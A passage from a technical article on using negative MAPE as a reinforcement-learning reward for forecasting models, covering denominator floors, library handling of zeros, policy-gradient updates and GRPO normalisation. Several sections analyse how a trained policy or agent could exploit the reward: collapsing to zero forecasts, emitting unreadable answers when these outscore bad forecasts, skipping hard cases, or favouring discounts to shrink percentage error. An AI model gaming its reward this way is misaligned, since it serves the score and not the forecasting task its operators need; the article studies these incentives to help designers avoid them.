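The forecaster who knew the process had a percentage error 18 times that of the one who always forecast 0.05. When the actual value *y* is tiny, |*f* − *y*|/*y* is almost the same as *f*/*y*, so the score is nearly proportional to the forecast *f*. A constant forecast of 5 is a hundred times as large as one of 0.05, and its score was a hundred times as bad. The scores in the first three rows don't estimate any fixed quantity, because the expected error is infinite. A simulation ten times as long would typically produce averages about ten times as large.

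### Putting a floor under the denominator

The usual fix is a denominator floor, which means dividing the error by a small constant ε instead of |*y*| whenever |*y*| is smaller than ε. This keeps every reward finite, but the forecast with the highest expected reward can still be zero.

Suppose a share *p* of the actuals are zero and all the others are 100, and the policy cannot tell in advance which will be which. For a forecast *f* between 0 and 100, the expected error is

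$$J(f) = p\,\frac{f}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\,\frac{100-f}{100}$$

Raising the forecast by one unit adds *p*/ε to the expected error through the zeros and removes (1 − *p*)/100 through the other actuals. Both amounts stay the same however high the forecast already is, so the best forecast lies at one end of the range. It is zero whenever

$$\frac{p}{\varepsilon} > \frac{1-p}{100}, \qquad\text{that is, whenever}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{100\,p}{1-p}$$

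and 100 when the inequality is reversed. If 1% of the actuals are zero, the forecast collapses to zero for any floor below 1.01. With a floor of exactly 1, a constant forecast of 100 has an expected error of 100%, and a constant forecast of zero has one of 99%. The first is exactly right 99 times out of 100, and it still loses. A floor of 5 cuts its expected error to 20%, and then it wins easily.

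More zeros require a higher floor, above 5.3 when 5% of the actuals are zero and above 25 when 20% are. Raising the floor gradually turns MAPE into absolute error. Once the floor exceeds 100, it replaces every denominator, so the reward becomes the absolute error divided by a constant, and the best forecast is the median.

Only zeros that the policy cannot foresee cause the collapse. If a shop sells nothing on Sundays because it is closed, a policy that knows the day of the week can forecast zero on Sundays and 100 on other days. Unannounced closures, power cuts and empty shelves are more dangerous because they are harder to predict.

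For other distributions, the optimal forecast is the (−1)-median with the weight 1/*y* replaced by 1/max(*y*, ε). It is zero when zeros account for more than half of the reweighted probability. For example, an item with Poisson-distributed sales averaging two units a day sells nothing on 13.5% of days. With a floor of 1, the best forecast is one unit, half the mean. With any floor below about 0.27, it is zero. A floor of 1 is reasonable here because one unit is the smallest amount the item can sell, but it fails for a product that usually sells 100.

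A floor also affects which models look best on data with many zeros. Lei, Ma and Jackson (2026), in *A Predict-then-Correct Loop*, trained a policy to correct another model's forecasts of Walmart sales. They report MAPE with a small positive floor, but their reward uses the absolute error. On products with erratic, intermittent sales, a neural network called N-BEATS had an absolute error 5.19% lower than the reference model's and a MAPE 26.85% higher. Four of the other comparison methods also had a lower absolute error but a higher MAPE. The weight that MAPE gives to days with few or no sales is a simpler explanation than overfitting, to which Lei and colleagues attribute the neural networks' poor results. Overfitting alone does not explain why the absolute error improved. The researchers excluded products with long runs of zeros and irregular spikes because they consider statistical and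 machine-learning models largely ineffective on them.

### Dropping zeros, adding a constant and changing units

Leaving out the zeros avoids dividing by zero, but the policy then learns to forecast how much will sell if anything sells. Suppose an item sells nothing on 60% of days and 10 units on the rest. Its mean is 4, but a policy trained without the zeros will forecast 10 every day. The reward usually makes forecasts too low, but here it makes them 2.5 times the mean. mlproject's *mean_absolute_percentage_error* ignores every actual smaller than 0.00001 and warns that the score then does not represent all the entries. That threshold is also too low to exclude the solar farm's dusk reading of 0.01.

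Another fix is to add a constant *c* to every actual and every forecast. The numerator stays the same and the denominator becomes *y* + *c*, which is never zero if *y* is non-negative and *c* is positive. In the example with 1% zeros, the best forecast is still zero for any constant below about 1.02, so a small constant is no safer than a small floor. A large constant works for the same reason that MAPE and absolute error agreed in de Myttenaere and colleagues' simulation when the data were shifted upwards. However, the result is no longer an ordinary percentage error. With a constant of 100, missing sales of 100 by 10 units counts as 5% instead of 10%.

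Changing the units doesn't affect plain MAPE, because the conversion factor cancels out, but it can make a large difference when there is a floor. With a floor of 1, the solar farm's MAPE is 0.9% in megawatt-hours, 18.9% in kilowatt-hours and 999% in watt-hours. Every actual is below the floor in megawatt-hours, so the score is really an absolute error. The floor has no effect in watt-hours, because even the dusk reading is 10.

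LightGBM uses a floor of 1. In the GitHub thread *Met 'abs(label) < 1', will convert them to '1'*, michael135 (2020) wanted a lower floor for data with values such as 0.1. A maintainer suggested multiplying the data by 10 or 100 before training, which lowers the floor relative to the data, and michael135 planned to divide the forecasts by the same factor afterwards. Scaling the data this way restores the relative weighting of small values, but it makes the collapse more likely if the data also contain zeros.

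### What common libraries do with a zero

A designer who takes the percentage error from a library also gets its treatment of zeros. Many libraries put a floor on the denominator that is so small it only prevents division by zero. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.mean_absolute_percentage_error* gives an example with four actuals, one of them zero with a forecast of 0.1, for which the function returns about 1.1 × 10¹⁴, implying a floor of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. aeon's *mean_absolute_percentage_error* likewise returns a large value instead of infinity. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.losses.MAPE* gives a floor of 10⁻⁷. With that floor, if the other actuals are 100, one unpredictable zero in a billion is enough to make zero the best forecast. The formula for the same loss in Keras' *Regression losses* shows no floor.

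CatBoost's *Regression*, like LightGBM, divides the absolute error by |*y*| or 1, whichever is larger. A floor of 1 is much safer for small counts, but in the example with 1% zeros it is still just low enough for the forecast to collapse.

The forecasting library Darts handles zero actuals differently in its training loss and its accuracy metric. Darts' *PyTorch Loss Functions* replaces the result of any division by zero with 0, so a zero actual adds nothing to the loss, whatever the forecast. If the loss is negated to make a reward, that 0 is the highest possible score. The accuracy metric instead raises an error if any actual is zero, and its documentation suggests using a scaled error. A team that trained with the loss and tested with the metric might not discover the zeros in its data until after training.

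In R, the function described in R Documentation's *Mean Absolute Percent Error* returns an infinite value or NaN ("not a number") if an actual value is zero, and *R/regr_mape.R* by default returns NaN if any actual value is within a small tolerance of zero. A single infinite or NaN reward makes the average of its batch infinite or NaN too, so every advantage that uses that average as its baseline is unusable.

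AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series* advises using MAPE only if all the series are positive. PyTorch Forecasting's *MAPE* assumes that actual values are zero or more and divides by |*y*|, but does not specify what happens at zero. The quickest way to find out is to pass the function an actual value of zero.

### Negative values and arbitrary zeros

Profits, temperature changes and a household's net electricity use after solar generation can all be negative. Such quantities usually pass through zero, so many actuals can lie close to it. Dividing by |*y*| pulls forecasts towards the outcomes closest to zero, which are not always the lowest, so the bias is not always downward.

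Suppose a firm has a 30% chance of losing 10 million dollars, a 30% chance of earning 40 million and a 40% chance of earning 100 million. Its expected profit is 49 million. MAPE weights each outcome by its probability divided by its absolute value, which gives 0.3/10 = 0.03, 0.3/40 = 0.0075 and 0.4/100 = 0.004. The loss therefore has 72% of the reweighted probability, and the MAPE-optimal forecast is a loss of 10 million. If we reverse every sign, the firm expects to lose 49 million, but the MAPE-optimal forecast is a profit of 10 million, which is far too high.

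On the Celsius scale, where zero is arbitrary, a forecast two degrees too high has an error of 10% on a day that reaches 20 °C and 2,000% on a day that reaches 0.1 °C. A policy trained on these errors would concentrate on days close to freezing, whether or not anyone needed better forecasts for them. Converting to kelvin, which has a true zero, prevents these extreme errors. But everyday temperatures in kelvin are all close to 300, so the percentage error becomes roughly the absolute error divided by a constant.

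### Inspecting a data set before training

These checks need only the historical actuals, the reward code and, for the last one, an existing forecasting model.

1. Confirm that the quantity has a true zero and cannot be negative. If it fails either test, choose another error measure.
2. Count the exact zeros and find out what caused them. Correct or remove those that stand for missing readings, and keep those that record a real absence of sales or output.
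3. Compute 1/|*y*| for every non-zero actual and find the share of the total that comes from the smallest 1% of values. If all the actuals were equal, the share would be 1%. For the solar farm, the dusk reading alone supplies 99.9%.
4. Count the actuals below a small threshold, then below half of it, leaving out exact zeros. If the second count is half the first or more, and this continues as the threshold shrinks, the expected error is probably infinite. For an exponential distribution the second count is about half, and for Gneiting's process it is about 71%. Data in whole units cannot support this check below one unit.
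5. Repeat the counts within groups of cases that look alike in advance, such as one product on ordinary weekdays. Zeros that remain within a group are the ones a policy cannot foresee.
6. Run the reward code on an actual of zero with forecasts of 0, 1 and 100 to find its floor, and express the floor in the data's units. If the typical non-zero actual is *M*, the best forecast is likely to be zero once the share of unforeseeable zeros exceeds roughly ε/(ε + *M*).
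7. Score three sets of forecasts on past data with the same code: zero every time, the historical median every time, and the output of an existing forecasting model. If zero scores best, a policy trained on this reward has an incentive to forecast zero too.

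## What the learning updates do with a negative-MAPE reward

Suppose that daily demand for a product is either 50 or 200 units, with equal chances, and that nothing the policy knows beforehand tells the two kinds of day apart. Mean demand is 125. Negative MAPE scores four possible forecasts as follows:

| Forecast | Reward if demand is 50 | Reward if demand is 200 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
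| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.375 |
| 125 | −1.5 | −0.375 | −0.94 |
| 200 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |

The best forecast is 50, and forecasting the mean is only slightly better than forecasting zero. Every forecast above 133 has a lower expected reward than a forecast of zero. The learning algorithm receives one reward at a time, not this table. Each reward is for a forecast it sampled on a day that happened to be slow or busy.

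### Following one update

Let the policy draw each forecast from a bell curve with centre *m* and standard deviation *s*. Lei and colleagues use a policy of this kind to sample corrections to retail forecasts. The learning rule for the centre is

$$\Delta m = \eta\,A\,\frac{f-m}{s^2}$$

where *A* is the advantage and η the step size. As *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains for language models, such rules estimate the gradient of the expected reward from sampled outputs and the rewards they earn.

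The policy starts with *m* = 125 and *s* = 10. The baseline is the average reward that this policy's forecasts would earn against the same actual value.

| Actual | Sampled forecast | Reward | Baseline | Advantage | Change in *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 115 | −1.30 | −1.50 | +0.20 | −0.02η |
| 50 | 135 | −1.70 | −1.50 | −0.20 | −0.02η |
| 200 | 115 | −0.425 | −0.375 | −0.05 | +0.005η |
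| 200 | 135 | −0.325 | −0.375 | +0.05 | +0.005η |

On a slow day, both samples lower the centre, because it moves towards the sample of 115, which beat the baseline, and away from the sample of 135, which fell short of it. On a busy day, both samples raise the centre, but only a quarter as much. The change is the step size divided by the actual value, which is η/50 on the slow day and η/200 on the busy day.

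The same holds for any positive actual. Moving the centre moves every sampled forecast with it, and each forecast's percentage error changes at a rate of 1/*y*, so the average update for a given actual is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta m \mid y] = \frac{\eta}{y}\,\Big[P(f<y)-P(f>y)\Big]$$

If nearly all the samples lie on one side of the actual *y*, the push towards *y* is η/*y*, however far away *y* is. Averaged over all possible actuals, the pushes cancel at the (−1)-median, because the same pushes determine the optimal forecast.

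With η = 100, a slow day lowers the centre by 2 units and a busy day raises it by 0.5. The centre falls by 0.75 a day on average, so it takes about 100 days to get from 125 to near 50. The average decrease then shrinks because some samples fall below 50. The centre settles at about 53 if *s* is 10 and at about 63 if *s* is 40. If the policy can also learn its spread, the reward favours a narrower one, and the centre then approaches 50.

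If the reward were the negative squared error, each day would push the centre in proportion to its distance from that day's value, so the centre would stay at 125. With the negative absolute error, slow and busy days would push equally hard in opposite directions, so the centre would stay wherever it was between 50 and 200.

These results are exact for a single centre that moves freely in small steps. In a neural network, adjusting one parameter changes many forecasts, so the network may not reach the optimum.

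Many training set-ups also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting model, usually measured by the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. *Learning Agentic Time Series Forecasting via Trajectory Distillation and Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this penalty a weight of 0.04. If the bell-curve policy started at 125 with a fixed spread of 10 and had the same penalty, its centre would stop at about 106. With a spread of 20, it would stop at about 74. A moderate shortfall after training may therefore mean only that the penalty stopped the policy from moving further.

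### Zero as a safe forecast

A forecast of zero always earns −1, which is never a good reward but avoids the −3 that a forecast of 200 earns on a slow day. In the two-outcome example, forecasting the mean would earn less on average than forecasting zero if demand on busy days were more than about 4.2 times demand on slow days. For a lognormal quantity, the same is true once σ exceeds about 0.75.

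The bell-curve policy cannot get stuck at zero in this example, because every actual value pushes its centre up while that centre is well below 50. A language model, however, chooses among separate strings of digits, so it can learn to write "0" without passing through the numbers in between.

A model that at first writes only 0, 125 or 200 would soon drop 200, whose expected reward is by far the lowest. The other two differ by only 0.06 in expected reward, while the reward for 125 varies between −1.5 and −0.375. The model would have to sample the forecast of 125 more than 300 times before its average lead over the forecast of 0 reached twice the standard error. A run of slow days early in training could push the model towards forecasting 0, and once it wrote almost nothing else, it would rarely sample the better forecast of 50. This is an inference from the update rule, and how often it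 happens in practice is an open question.

An agent that corrects another model's forecast may also be able to forecast zero. Lei and colleagues let their policy change a forecast by −100% to +200%, and a −100% correction produces a forecast of zero. Their reward uses absolute error, so forecasting zero does not guarantee a particular score.

### Penalties for unreadable answers

If unreadable answers also get a reward of −1, they score higher than any forecast above twice the actual value. A model that tends to forecast too high could then raise its average reward by giving unreadable answers more often.

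Tao and colleagues' agent, Cast-R1, is an eight-billion-parameter language model that runs diagnostic tools on a series, calls one of four forecasting models and revises the result. It receives a reward of −1 if either of the tags around its answer is missing. Answers with both tags earn between 0 and 1.2, so a missing tag is always the worst outcome. The accuracy part of the reward, weighted 0.7, is a score between 0 and 1 based on a normalised squared error, not on MAPE.

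If negative MAPE replaced that score, a complete answer's reward could fall below −1. An answer that earned nothing for trend, seasonality or peaks would still get a constant 0.1 for its length, so its reward would fall below −1 once its percentage error exceeded 157%. With full marks for everything else, the threshold would be 214%. A forecast of 200 on a day when demand is 50 has an error of 300%.

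*Vision-LLMs for Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting* (2025) trains a model to forecast mobile-network traffic and subtracts 0.5 from the reward if the model's answer cannot be decoded. Its accuracy score also lies between 0 and 1, and a readable forecast of the right length never earns less than 0. A fixed penalty works in both systems because the accuracy score has a lower bound, while negative MAPE has none.

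Supervised training beforehand can hide the problem. Tao and colleagues discard malformed answers from the demonstrations their model first imitates. A model that almost always writes readable answers seldom samples an unreadable one, so it has few chances to learn that such answers earn a higher reward.

### Noise in the updates

In the example, the average update lowers the centre by 0.0075η, but single updates vary far more than that, by an amount that depends on the baseline. The table gives the number of sampled forecasts needed before the average update is as large as its standard error, with *m* = 125 and *s* = 10.

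| Baseline | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| None | 223 |
| Expected reward over both kinds of day (−0.94) | 67 |
| Expected reward given the day's actual (−1.5 or −0.375) | 10 |

The last baseline works best because it removes the part of the reward that is due to the day rather than the forecast. On a slow day, every forecast near 125 gets a reward of about −1.5, which doesn't indicate whether 115 is better than 135. Using the actual value in the baseline does not bias the average update, provided that the sampled forecast does not affect that value.

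One way to get such a baseline with little computation is to score a reference forecast against the same actual value. *TimeHF* (2025) does this when fine-tuning a forecasting model, using the supervised model's prediction as the reference. Lei and colleagues build the comparison into their reward, which is a constant multiplied by the difference between the original model's absolute error and the corrected forecast's. A percentage version of either would be less noisy than plain negative MAPE but have the same optimum, because the reference forecast's error does not depend on what the policy does.

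Small actuals cause noise that no baseline removes. Suppose demand is one unit on one day in a hundred. The average update on such a day is η/1, so with η = 100 the centre falls by 100 units, from 125 to 25. An ordinary slow day moves it by 2 units.

The updates may have infinite variance even when the average reward is finite. The average push depends on the mean of 1/*y*, but its variance depends on the mean of 1/*y*², and 1/*y*² grows much faster than 1/*y* as *y* approaches zero. If the probability of an actual below ε is ε², the mean of 1/*y* is finite but the mean of 1/*y*² is infinite. Larger batches would then reduce the noise more slowly than usual, and an occasional batch would still produce a huge update. A denominator floor prevents this by limiting the push to η/ε.

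Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the methods that Cazaux and colleagues use, divides the new probability of a sampled forecast by the old one and stops rewarding changes once this ratio leaves a narrow range around 1. This safeguard does not limit the advantage. Each round of training starts with a ratio of 1, so the first step is still proportional to the full advantage, even if it is −99. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about several variants of GRPO, which change the optimisation but leave a continuous, unbounded reward as it is.

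### Learning what reward to expect

PPO usually gets its baseline from a second neural network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward from the available information. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the critic uses more memory and computation, and that its inaccurate estimates cause instability in long sequences. Negative MAPE makes the critic's predictions harder to learn, though the argument below rests on arithmetic rather than measurements.

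In the solar farm example, nine daylight hours earned −0.1 each and the dusk hour earned −99. A critic normally learns by reducing its squared error. If its dusk estimate is off by 1%, the squared error is 0.98, the same as the total from 98 daylight hours in which its estimate is off by 0.1, the entire reward. Training can therefore reduce the critic's error most by improving its dusk estimate, even if its daylight estimates stay poor.

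The critic's poor estimates for daylight hours then affect the policy's updates. If the critic predicts −1.1 for an hour in which every reasonable forecast gets a reward of about −0.1, every sampled forecast gets an advantage of about +1. The update makes all of them more likely, even those slightly worse than the others. These mistakes cancel over enough samples, but they slow learning in the hours when the farm produces nearly all its power.

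The critic also has to track the expected reward as the policy changes. In the demand example, the expected reward rises from −0.94 to −0.375 as the centre falls from 125 to 50. When the expected percentage error is infinite, the critic has no finite value to learn for any forecast except zero.

### Small series in a shared policy

Companies often train one policy on thousands of series. A retailer might have 10 products that each sell about 1,000 units a day and 90 that each sell about 10, so the small products account for about 8% of the units sold. If the policy's percentage error is 5% on the large products and 40% on the small ones, which are harder to predict relative to their size, the MAPE is 36.5%, and the small products contribute almost 99% of it. Perfect forecasts for the large products would lower the MAPE by only 0.5 percentage points, while reducing the error on the small products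 from 40% to 39% would lower it by 0.9 points.

How this affects learning depends on which parameters the series share. If a parameter raises every forecast by the same number of units, one small product has a hundred times as much influence on its update as one large product. If a parameter raises every forecast by the same percentage, each product has about equal influence, and the small products dominate because there are more of them. If sales of large products rise by 20% on public holidays and sales of small ones do not change, training will keep a single holiday adjustment for all products near zero because the 90 small products need none, and the retailer will be about 2,000 units short on each holiday.

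A policy given each product's usual volume could learn a separate adjustment for each product. Low-volume series do the most harm when the network is too small, or training too short, to learn these adjustments.

Rescaling the data does not help. Benziane and colleagues divide each demand series by its mean before training. This puts series of different sizes on a common scale for an error measured in units, but it leaves percentage errors unchanged. Weighting each case by its product's average sales would restore the influence of high-selling products, but each product's best forecast would still be its (−1)-median, because the weight does not depend on that day's actual sales.

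### Agents that choose among models

An agent that chooses among existing models learns an average reward for each choice. If all the models have the same information, the agent learns to prefer one that forecasts low. Given one model that always forecasts the mean of 125 and another that always forecasts 100, it will choose the second, because its expected error is 75%, compared with 94% for the first.

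Negative MAPE can also favor a constant low forecast over a better-informed one. Suppose slow days, with a value of 50, and busy days, with a value of 200, are equally common, and a model predicts which kind of day it will be correctly four times in five. Its error is 300% when it wrongly forecasts 200 and 75% when it wrongly forecasts 50, so its expected error is 37.5%. A model that forecasts 50 every day has the same expected error, even though it misses by an average of 75 units a day and the informed model by only 30. An agent rewarded with negative MAPE would have no reason to prefer the informed model, and if that model's accuracy dropped to 79%, the agent would learn to avoid it.

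The agent can also rate a model lower because it was used in a difficult hour. Q-learning, a common method for these agents, keeps an estimated value for each choice and moves it a fraction of the way towards each new result. If that fraction is 0.1 and future rewards are ignored, a model with an estimated value of −0.1 that receives a reward of −99 during the solar farm's dusk hour has its estimate drop to about −10. The estimate then needs 44 ordinary results to get back to within 0.1 of its old value. This may take a long time, because the agent now chooses that model only when exploring at random, although the other models might have done just as badly at dusk.

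### The rewards published agents use

Feng and Zhang (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning based Dynamic Model Selection for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, trained Q-learning agents to choose among models that forecast the next hour's electricity use at the University of Texas at Dallas. They considered a reward based on the chosen model's percentage error. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign that would give smaller errors a higher reward.) They rejected this reward before testing it because it does not depend on which model was used the hour before. That is a weak reason, since an agent can learn from a reward that depends only on its current choice. Lei and colleagues set up their corrections as this kind of problem, known as a contextual bandit.

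Feng and Zhang tested a reward based on the change in percentage error from one hour to the next, and Q-learning had trouble converging. They explain that the size of the errors depends on the time as well as the model. For example, the campus load is more erratic from 8 a.m. onward. If the worst model is off by 2% at 7 a.m. and the best by 5% at 8 a.m., an agent that switches from the worst to the best has made the right choice, but the error still rises by three points.

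The final reward was the improvement in the chosen model's rank, which does not depend on how hard the hour is to forecast. The resulting system had a MAPE of 5.61% over the test year, against 8.74% for the best single model. This result supports rewarding ranks and shows that a system can reach a low MAPE without using MAPE as the reward.

Three newer agents do not learn from MAPE either, though two of them report a percentage error:

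| Agent | Reward | Accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and Zhang | Improvement in rank | MAPE, normalised absolute error |
| Lei and colleagues | Reduction in absolute error | MAPE, absolute error, root mean squared error |
| Benziane and colleagues | Exponential of minus the squared error | Symmetric MAPE, scaled absolute error |
| Tao and colleagues | Scores for accuracy, trend, seasonality, peaks and length | Squared error, absolute error |

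These accuracy measures all discard the sign of the error, so they cannot show whether the trained agent forecasts too low. In *Decision tree and reinforcement learning for contextual electricity consumption forecasting in buildings*, an agent that picks between two models receives a reward of 1 if its choice had the lower error and 0 otherwise. For any one actual value, the forecast with the lower absolute error also has the lower percentage error, so this reward does not give small actual values extra weight.

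In January 2026, Wu, Ma and Aliev published a study in *Scientific Reports* of an agent that forecasts electricity demand and prices in the US PJM market. According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the agent's price MAPE was 3.8%, compared with 4.5% for a standard neural network. The summary says the agent balances demand and price errors but gives no reward formula or signed error. The MAPE is a test result, and as Feng and Zhang's system shows, a test result does not show which reward the agent was trained on. The comparison in Time-R1, where MAPE did worse than squared and absolute error, is still the most direct evidence on MAPE as a training reward.

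### Agents that choose their targets or affect the outcome

So far, the policy has had to forecast every case, and its forecasts have not affected the outcomes. If either condition fails, negative MAPE creates further incentives. The examples below come from reasoning about the formula, not from experiments.

The agent in *Rethinking Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) decides at which steps its output counts. It turns the absolute error into a quality score between 0 and 1, and an output earns a positive reward only if its quality exceeds a threshold. The agent therefore learns to answer when its output is likely to exceed that threshold. With negative MAPE, an agent that earned 0 for skipping a case could never gain by forecasting, because no forecast can earn more than 0. If skipping earned −0.2 instead, the agent would learn to forecast only when its expected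 error was below 20%. These cases would mostly be large, steady series, and the agent would skip the product in the demand example, where even the best forecast has an expected error of 37.5%.

Forecasts affect outcomes when a shop uses them to order stock. Suppose the shop orders exactly what the policy forecasts and records its sales as the actual, so sales can't exceed the forecast. With a forecast of 50, the shop sells 50 on both slow and busy days, and the percentage error is always zero. The data omit the 150 more units it could have sold on each busy day. A forecast of 10 also gives zero error, because the shop sells all 10. Any forecast from 1 to 50 earns the maximum reward, so the updates no longer keep the centre from falling below 50.

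If the agent also set prices, it could lower its percentage error by selling more. A miss of 20 units is 20% of sales of 100 but 10% of sales of 200, so the reward would favour discounts that raised sales even if they lost money. The shop can avoid the stock problem by estimating the demand it failed to meet and using that as the actual, but this does not remove the incentive to discount.

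## Normalising rewards within a group of sampled forecasts

Without normalisation, a reward of negative MAPE moves a policy further on slow days than on busy ones, so the policy drifts towards the (−1)-median. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) divides advantages by the spread of the rewards. When each forecast is a single number, this division cancels the extra influence of slow days, so a policy trained on negative MAPE can end up near the ordinary median instead.

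### GRPO step by step

GRPO samples several answers to one prompt. Suppose the prompt lists a shop's past sales and the model writes three forecasts for tomorrow: 80, 100 and 120. Tomorrow has only one actual, so the reward code scores all three against the same number. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r + c}$$

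The small constant *c* prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. Cazaux and colleagues use this formula to train forecasting models. The group mean replaces PPO's critic, so GRPO needs no second network.

Because these advantages are relative, the best forecasts in a group get positive advantages even if all the forecasts are poor. Zhou and colleagues warn that this may encourage safe but uninformative output, such as a flat line at the mean.

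Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. This variant omits two of GRPO's divisions. Dividing by the length of the answer makes the penalty per word smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with both methods, and Dr. GRPO kept the answers from growing ever longer without making them less accurate.

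By default, the training library described in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. A team can turn this division on or off with the `scale_rewards` setting, without changing its reward code.

### How the actual value cancels

The table scores the three forecasts with negative MAPE, once for a slow day and once for a busy one.

| Actual | Forecast | Reward | Minus group mean | Divided by standard deviation |
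|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | −0.60 | +0.40 | +1.22 |
| 50 | 100 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 120 | −1.40 | −0.40 | −1.22 |
| 200 | 80 | −0.60 | −0.10 | −1.22 |
| 200 | 100 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 120 | −0.40 | +0.10 | +1.22 |

After subtraction of the mean, the slow day's rewards are four times as large as the busy day's. The slow day's standard deviation is also four times as large, 0.327 against 0.082, so the division makes the two days equal. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives 1.00 instead of 1.22, again on both days.)

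To see why this always happens, write *e<sub>i</sub>* = |*f<sub>i</sub>* − *y*| for the absolute error of each forecast. The reward is −*e<sub>i</sub>*/|*y*|, and every forecast in the group has the same *y*. The factor 1/|*y*| therefore multiplies both the centred rewards and their standard deviation. Leaving out the tiny constant,

$$A_i = \frac{(\bar e-e_i)/|y|}{\sigma_e/|y|} = \frac{\bar e-e_i}{\sigma_e}$$

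A reward of minus the absolute error would give the same advantages as a MAPE reward. This result is derived mathematically, and no published experiment appears to have tested it with MAPE. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove more generally that multiplying a score by a positive factor that depends only on the outcome leaves the standardised advantages unchanged.

The cancellation also solves some of the problems with small actuals. The solar farm's dusk hour, with its 9,900% error, no longer produces a larger update than a daylight hour. A denominator floor cancels too, because the whole group shares it. In the example where 1% of actuals are zero and the rest are 100, a floor of 1 made zero the best forecast, but a policy trained with standard GRPO would move towards 100. Without a floor, an actual of exactly zero still produces infinite rewards.

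Weights that a designer adds on purpose cancel as well. If a retailer multiplies the reward by ten for its most important product, the advantages stay the same. To give that product more weight, the retailer would have to multiply the advantages after the division.

One very bad forecast can still shrink the differences between the other forecasts' advantages when rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues give an example with errors of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 2. The last error inflates the standard deviation so much that the advantages of the best two forecasts differ by only 0.012, although one error is ten times the other.

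### Which forecast the policy learns

The ice-cream seller in the earlier example sells 50 tubs on 40% of days, 100 on 30% and 200 on 30%. If a group contains one forecast of 50 and one of 100, standardisation gives the closer forecast an advantage of +1 and the other −1. The forecast of 50 is closer on rainy days, when the seller sells 50 tubs, and the forecast of 100 is closer on all others, so 100 has an average advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. If GRPO subtracts only the mean, 50 has the higher average advantage, because its expected error is 37.5%, compared with 55% for 100.

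The median wins any such comparison at least half the time, because it is closer than any higher forecast when the actual is at or below the median, and closer than any lower forecast when the actual is at or above it. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that groups of two can change the direction of learning even when outcomes are certain. In its example, three actions earn 0, 1 and 3. The true gradient makes the middle action less likely, since it earns less than the average of 1.33. The standardised update doesn't change the middle action's probability, because that action beats one of the others and loses to the other.

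For larger groups, take the bell-curve policy with centre *m* and standard deviation *s*, and suppose it is narrow enough that nearly every group lies entirely above or entirely below the actual. The errors then differ by exactly as much as the forecasts do, whatever the actual is. Each day moves the centre up or down by about η/*s*, and the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta m] \approx \frac{\eta}{s}\,\Big[P(y>m)-P(y<m)\Big]$$

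This is zero at the ordinary median. With large groups and *s* = 10, the ice-cream seller's centre settles at about 97 tubs, compared with about 58 when GRPO subtracts only the mean. As the policy narrows further, the two values approach 100 and 50. A wide policy is less predictable because its forecasts often fall on both sides of the actual value. With *s* = 40, the centres are about 94 and 70.

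The argument hardly depends on the error measure. Squared error normally trains a policy to forecast the mean, but it ranks forecasts on one side of the actual by their distance from it, and over a narrow range its rewards are almost evenly spaced. Standard GRPO on squared error therefore also moves a narrow policy towards the median. A designer who switches from MAPE to squared error to get the mean also has to turn off the division by the group's standard deviation.

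Standardisation can also make the training log misleading. If the ice-cream seller's policy starts by forecasting 50 and moves to 100, its average reward falls from −0.375 to −0.55, even though the updates follow the formula.

### Where the cancellation fails

The cancellation requires every forecast in the group to have the same denominator and the division to use that group's own standard deviation. The table gives the advantage of the best of the three forecasts under four kinds of normalisation.

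| Normalisation | Actual 50 | Actual 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean only | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Also divide by the group's standard deviation | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Divide instead by the standard deviation of all six rewards | 1.16 | 0.29 |
| Divide instead by the group's standard deviation plus 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

Subtracting only the mean, as Dr. GRPO does, keeps the full weight of 1/|*y*|. Ye and colleagues, and Bereket and Leskovec (2025) in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, prove that this multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/*G*, where *G* is the group size, without changing its direction. Training therefore pulls the policy towards the (−1)-median.

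Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch also preserves the fourfold difference, because every group has the same divisor. *Part I* (2025) recommends subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, which produced more accurate models on mathematics problems in its experiments. With negative MAPE, that choice would bring back the low forecasts. One group with a tiny actual value could also inflate the divisor and shrink the updates for every other group.

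The stabilising constant matters when it is large relative to the spread of the rewards. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by |*y*| gives

$$A_i = \frac{\bar e-e_i}{\sigma_e + c\,|y|}$$

so a larger constant reduces the advantages more on busy days. The 0.1 in the table is unrealistically large for a stabilising constant. In one of their experiments, Ye and colleagues used 0.000001, which would matter only if the sampled forecasts differed by about a millionth of the actual. A constant that is harmless early in training can still become important as the policy narrows.

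Forecasts of several periods are a more common exception. Suppose the actuals are 50 on Monday and 200 on Tuesday. A forecast of 60 and 200 has errors of 20% and 0%, and a forecast of 50 and 170 has errors of 0% and 15%. The second has the lower MAPE (7.5% against 10%) but the larger total error (30 units against 10). No single factor converts total error into MAPE, so the two measures still rank the forecasts differently after standardisation.

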